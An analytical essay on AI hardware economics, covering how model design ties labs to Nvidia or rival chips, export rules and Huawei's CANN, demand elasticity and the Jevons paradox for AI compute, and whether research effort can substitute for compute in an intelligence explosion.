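An agent can rewrite a model's kernels in days, but it can't change the model's shape without retraining it. Suppose a chip multiplies matrices in blocks 256 numbers wide, and a model's experts are 384 wide. Each expert needs two blocks, which have room for 512 numbers, so the chip wastes a quarter of its arithmetic. A chip with blocks 128 wide needs three and wastes nothing. A clever kernel may recover some of the first chip's loss.

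Networks affect a model's design too. Google's network joins about 8,000 TPUs without the switches Nvidia uses in its racks, so data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between. Sparse models spread their experts across the system, so they are easier to run with switches.

This kind of fit can tie people to Nvidia even if they never write CUDA code. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies have designed their open models for GPUs, so the models run best on Nvidia's chips when other companies offer them to customers or adapt them for a particular business. Patel argues that much of what people call the CUDA moat is this effect. If he is right, coding agents will do little to weaken it.

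Designing models for particular chips can also work against Nvidia. Patel says DeepSeek shaped its V4 model for both Blackwell and Huawei's chips. According to press reports that FUNDA cites, DeepSeek also gave Huawei early access to V4 to prepare its software, but gave Nvidia and AMD nothing comparable. The damage to Nvidia was small, because V4 ran on its GPUs from the start and sped up within weeks. A model designed only for Huawei's Ascend chips or Google's TPUs would be a bigger problem. Google could produce one, but its open Gemma models have not yet drawn many users away from GPUs.

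Nvidia publishes its own open models, called Nemotron, and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Both give it some influence over what developers choose to run.

OpenAI's interest in TPUs will test how strong the effect is. In the interview, Patel said TPUs might be a terrible choice for OpenAI, whose models are much sparser than Anthropic's, and that GPUs might be an equally bad choice for training Anthropic's and Google's models. Parekh reports that a few months later OpenAI was looking for an engineer to lead work on optimising its best models for training and inference on TPUs. Either the mismatch matters less than Patel suggested, or OpenAI is willing to design future models differently.

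### Export rules and China's separate software

The US government can block Nvidia's sales through export rules. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the first rules, and the government banned both in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20, which lost its market in April 2025. While these chips were legal to export, they made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI chip sales, by Epoch AI's estimate.

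Each new rule makes it riskier for a Chinese laboratory to build on CUDA, because its next shipment of Nvidia chips may never arrive. The alternative is Huawei's Ascend chips with CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. During 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' official peak rates. As more engineers use CANN, they find more of its faults and write more software for it, as happened with CUDA.

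DeepSeek failed to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but in December 2026 it said that the Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. It also published the code it uses, so other companies can copy it. DeepSeek gave no sign that it had moved its main training runs to Ascend, and training demands more of a chip's software and reliability than serving live traffic does.

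Nvidia has already absorbed most of the direct loss of sales in China. It forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming none from AI computing in Chinese data centres. China is also a smaller part of the market than its number of laboratories suggests. It had just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

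The greater danger is that Huawei will one day sell chips abroad with software funded by its sales in China. For now, the export rules also prevent this, since they deny Huawei the memory and manufacturing it would need. Huang has argued that keeping Nvidia out of China strengthens Huawei's platform. He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the growth of Huawei's CANN software supports his argument.

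The rules also bring legal risks. Digital Journal's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) describes growing questions about Nvidia's financial disclosures and its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities have investigated over suspected shipments of restricted chips to China. Huang has since returned as chief executive after leaving the post, and CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* reports that his reinstatement has increased scrutiny in Congress.

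### Which threats depend on cheap porting?

The following order runs from the threat that depends most on cheap porting to the one that depends least.

1. **Sales of in-house chips to other companies.** Ordinary customers have their own CUDA programs and no kernel specialists. Google can reach them only if somebody, or some agent, makes the move cheap.

2. **The bargaining power of large buyers.** OpenAI or Meta can easily afford a port, but a threat to leave is more convincing if it takes weeks than if it takes a year. Warrants and investments affect the price whatever the port costs.

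3. **In-house chips for a company's own models.** Cheap porting lowers the number of chips at which a design pays off and may bring in smaller firms. The largest buyers never needed it. Google's TPUs already made up about a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Google wrote most of their software before agents could help much.

4. **Specialised inference chips.** Their makers can support a few popular models by hand. They are short of memory, which no agent can add.

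5. **Models designed for another chip.** Here a laboratory has to change its design and train a new model. Cheap porting might even help Nvidia, since agents could quickly adapt such a model to GPUs as far as its shape allows.

6. **Export rules.** A Chinese laboratory that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to move at any price. Agents make the move less painful, and they could make it just as easy to return if Washington lifted the rules.

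## Do software gains reduce the demand for chips or ease the compute shortage?

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, wiping out close to $600 billion of its market value, a record one-day loss for a US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. DeepSeek's low training cost set off the fall. DeepSeek had published the figure a month earlier, but it reached a wide audience only when the company's R1 model became popular.

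Some investors feared that cheap Chinese models would end American dominance of AI. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) described this threat the same day. Others reasoned that if a laboratory could train a leading model with a tenth of the usual computing power, the industry would need far fewer chips. The share price doesn't show how much each fear contributed.

Chip sales kept growing, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than tripled between autumn 2024 and autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware puts the capital spending of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at about $410 billion in 2025 and expects $725 billion in 2026, though these totals include buildings and equipment other than chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Investors who sold Nvidia's shares because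 they expected orders to drop quickly were wrong, but these figures don't show that efficiency caused the growth.

### When efficiency increases the number of chips

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the scare by citing the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places.

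Suppose better software makes each chip k times as productive, and competition forces AI companies to pass the whole saving on to customers. The price of AI output falls to 1/k of its old level. How much more customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, customers buy k^ε times as much. Each chip produces k times as much, so the number of chips needed changes by a factor of

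k^ε / k = k^(ε−1)

If software lets each chip produce four times as much, customers buy twice as much output when the elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.5, which takes half as many chips as before. When ε is 1.5, they buy eight times as much, which takes twice as many chips. When ε is 1, the number of chips needed doesn't change.

The rebound is weaker if AI companies keep part of the saving. If they only halve their prices after the fourfold gain, then with ε = 1.5 customers buy 2.8 times as much output, and the industry needs 29% fewer chips even though demand is elastic.

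The formula also assumes that companies can get more chips at the old price. In a shortage, the number of chips is fixed for a while, so prices have to adjust. If a software gain raises output k-fold, customers will buy all of it only if its price falls by a factor of k^(1/ε). The income from each chip then changes by a factor of k^(1−1/ε). For k = 4, that income rises 59% if ε is 1.5 and falls 75% if ε is 0.5. When demand is elastic, this software gain gives users four times the output but also increases competition for chips, because each chip is worth more to its owner and Nvidia could charge more for it.

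### What buyers do when prices fall

The best evidence on ε comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of AI models. Several companies often sell the same open model there at different prices. Demirer and colleagues compared sellers of the same model on the same day and found an elasticity of 1.11, or 1.08 with fewer controls.

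With an elasticity of 1.11, a fourfold efficiency gain would raise demand for chips by 17%. But a customer who switches to a cheaper seller of the same model adds nothing to total demand, so the elasticity for the whole market must be lower. Demirer and colleagues therefore think a rebound above 100% is unlikely in the short run. Their estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. In addition, OpenRouter's software chooses the seller for many requests partly by price, so some of the measured response doesn't reflect customers' decisions. Demand may respond more strongly over several years, because companies need time to find uses for AI.

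A price experiment in summer 2026 had a much bigger effect. OpenAI cut the list prices of two new models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and OpenRouter took a further 50% off for 19 days. For most of that time, Luna cost 90% less than before and Terra 60% less. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold. Customers therefore spent about 1.4 times as much on Luna as before and 2.2 times as much on Terra.

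These figures describe demand for two models, and customers could easily switch to them from others. OpenRouter calculates that about three-quarters of the market share they gained came from OpenAI's competitors. This is only limited evidence of switching, because one model's share can rise only if another's falls, and the number of tokens from other companies' models rose slightly. The discounts may have increased total use, but both models were less than three weeks old when the offer began, so their use might have grown anyway. Some developers may also have moved their purchases from OpenAI's own service to OpenRouter to get the extra discount.

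The number of tokens is also an imperfect measure of demand for chips. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, yet the average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025, as Demirer and colleagues found. Customers moved to better models instead of paying less for the same quality. If the better models need more arithmetic per token, demand for chips can grow faster than the number of tokens.

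### Why rising spending proves little

The cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen faster than chip spending has risen. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Less than 18 months later, Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes it to market forces, better hardware and better algorithms.

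If lower prices were the only reason people bought more AI, these trends would imply an elasticity of about 1.36, since 13^(ε−1) = 2.5 when k is 13 and the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold. But people also bought more because models became able to do work that no earlier model could do at any price, more people learned to use them, and laboratories bought chips for products they expected to sell later.

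Spending on chips can rise even when efficiency gains hold it down. Suppose a fourfold efficiency gain comes in a year when better models triple the amount of AI that people want at every price. With ε = 0.5, the efficiency gain halves the number of chips needed and the new demand triples it, so the industry buys 50% more chips. Without the efficiency gain, it would have bought three times as many as before. An observer who sees only the 50% increase can't tell whether efficiency limited the increase or caused all of it.

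Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, written shortly after the DeepSeek scare, relies heavily on the fact that spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms kept improving. That trend refutes the idea that efficiency always reduces spending, but it can't show what spending would have been without the better algorithms.

The article's other arguments that software gains can raise demand for chips are more useful. An algorithm that works at every scale makes a very large training run more rewarding, so a laboratory may buy more chips to train a better model. DeepSeek's main changes to its model were of this kind. Cheap AI can also replace other things that companies pay for, above all human work. Wages make up about 60% of US output and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending on chips could grow a lot if AI can do most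 jobs.

The elasticity of demand for AI could start above one and later fall below it, as it did for ordinary computers. Computing got steadily cheaper, and until 2000 spending on it rose to about 1% of US output. After the dot-com crash that share fell, although computers kept improving. Most people who wanted a computer had one, and a second was worth much less to them. Efficiency gains have had different effects in other markets. Epoch AI notes that more efficient use of water has often increased consumption, while cars with better fuel economy have mostly saved fuel.

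### Faster chips and better algorithms

A laboratory that can't buy enough chips cares more about how many experiments it can run than about total world demand. Better kernels and engines immediately let it run more experiments on the chips it has. But utilisation has a maximum, so the laboratory can get most of this gain only once per chip generation.

If a laboratory trains at 21% of its chips' peak performance, as in the Beam run, and its engineers raise that to 40%, the same chips do 1.9 times as much work. Better algorithms reduce the amount of arithmetic needed, with no comparable limit in sight. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the standard estimate for 2012 to 2023 is that the computing needed to pretrain a model of a given ability fell about threefold a year. At that rate, the engineers' improvement equals about seven months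 of algorithmic progress, and five years of progress would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 243.

MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that software progress was much faster from 2023 to 2025, at 16- to 60-fold a year. Its estimate includes improvements made after pretraining and measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. Catching up is probably easier than being first, so progress at the frontier may be slower.

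Algorithmic gains may depend on having more chips. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises experiments with many of the past decade's improvements. Most of them saved a similar, modest amount of computing at any scale, and together they raised training efficiency less than tenfold. Most of the decade's gains came from a few changes that save more computing as training runs get larger. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would have missed much of that progress.

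### Can research effort replace compute?

AI may soon supply far more research effort than people can. Whether that would speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips depends on how well effort can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is a different quantity from ε. In a standard model, the effective research input F depends on research compute, K, and labour, L:

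F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute, which the table sets to 0.5, starting from K = L = 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), and at σ = 0 the scarcer input alone determines the result.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 100 times the labour, twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 33 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 3.9 |
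| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 0.5, no amount of extra labour can double the research input, but software that doubles the output of every chip nearly does. If σ is 2, the same software adds only about 8%, because clever researchers can already get by with few experiments. Stack optimisation is therefore most valuable to research where compute is the tightest limit.

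In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one firm in one year. Their method assumes that firms minimise costs, in which case a firm should raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ per cent when compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages.

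The first model estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) at 2.58, which would mean that labour substitutes for compute very well. The second model, which assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because computing became much cheaper over the decade, while experiments close to the size of the largest models became more expensive as those models grew.

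The data aren't good enough to show which of the two models is right. The laboratories don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every firm in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, although that number is one of the two inputs whose changes the second model is meant to explain. Whitfill and Wu concede that the estimate could be badly wrong. The staff figures include people who do no research, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements. According to *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its research, Whitfill and Anson Ho have since argued that the debate needs experiments because its data are shakier than most people realise.

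The difference matters most for predictions of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without any new chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms, A, grows at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where θ is a constant, φ describes how past progress affects the next discovery, and λ is below one if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. If σ is above one, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1. This is the same as returns to research above one, and three of the four ranges in *Estimating Idea Production* include values on both sides of that line. If σ is below one, the fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on F, and an explosion requires φ > 1. A constant number of human researchers could then have set one off without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

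Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict the results of big ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is reliable, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. For Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances, ran some small tests and found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of that work objects that careful researchers could in principle predict a large gain at full scale from small runs that show little or no gain, but accepts that many of today's secret methods may be hard to predict in this way. Past researchers also had no reason to limit the compute they used for experiments as drastically as a laboratory with millions of AI researchers and few spare chips would.

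Later work has not filled this gap in the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can take over research from people, but deliberately leaves out the possibility that a lack of compute for training or experiments stops the process.

### What AI has saved the laboratories so far

AlphaEvolve cut training time at Google by 1%, an early measured software gain. OpenAI has reported larger gains. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that run the company's service. Together with other kernel work, this cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, so the same budget buys 25% more output. Sol also designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the small draft model it uses for speculative decoding, and restarted or corrected training when something went wrong.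 The new draft model made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

Both figures describe a working service, so they are more informative than most kernel benchmarks. But OpenAI doesn't give the starting speed or say how much its engineers would have saved without Sol, and people still directed the work. In the FastKernels test, agents changed the speed of language models by no more than 6%.

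These savings explain only part of the price cuts that followed a day later. If they combined perfectly, they would reduce costs by about 30%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, and none for Sol. OpenAI also credits better models and routing, but gives no separate figures for them. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to competition with Anthropic and pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Price cuts are therefore a poor guide to how much more work a chip can do.

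Whether the savings speed up research depends on how the laboratory uses the freed chips. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, of which 60,000 serve customers and 40,000 do research and training. If software improvements let it serve the same demand with 20% fewer chips, 12,000 are freed, enough to expand research and training by 30%. If the laboratory instead cuts its prices and customers use 25% more, serving takes up all 60,000 again and leaves no extra chips for research. OpenAI says demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity, so some of the savings have probably gone to serving customers.

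The coding agents used in AI research also need chips. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling roughly every month. Six more months at that rate would mean a 64-fold increase. Unless the agents come to need much less compute, they will compete for chips with the experiments they are supposed to make more productive.
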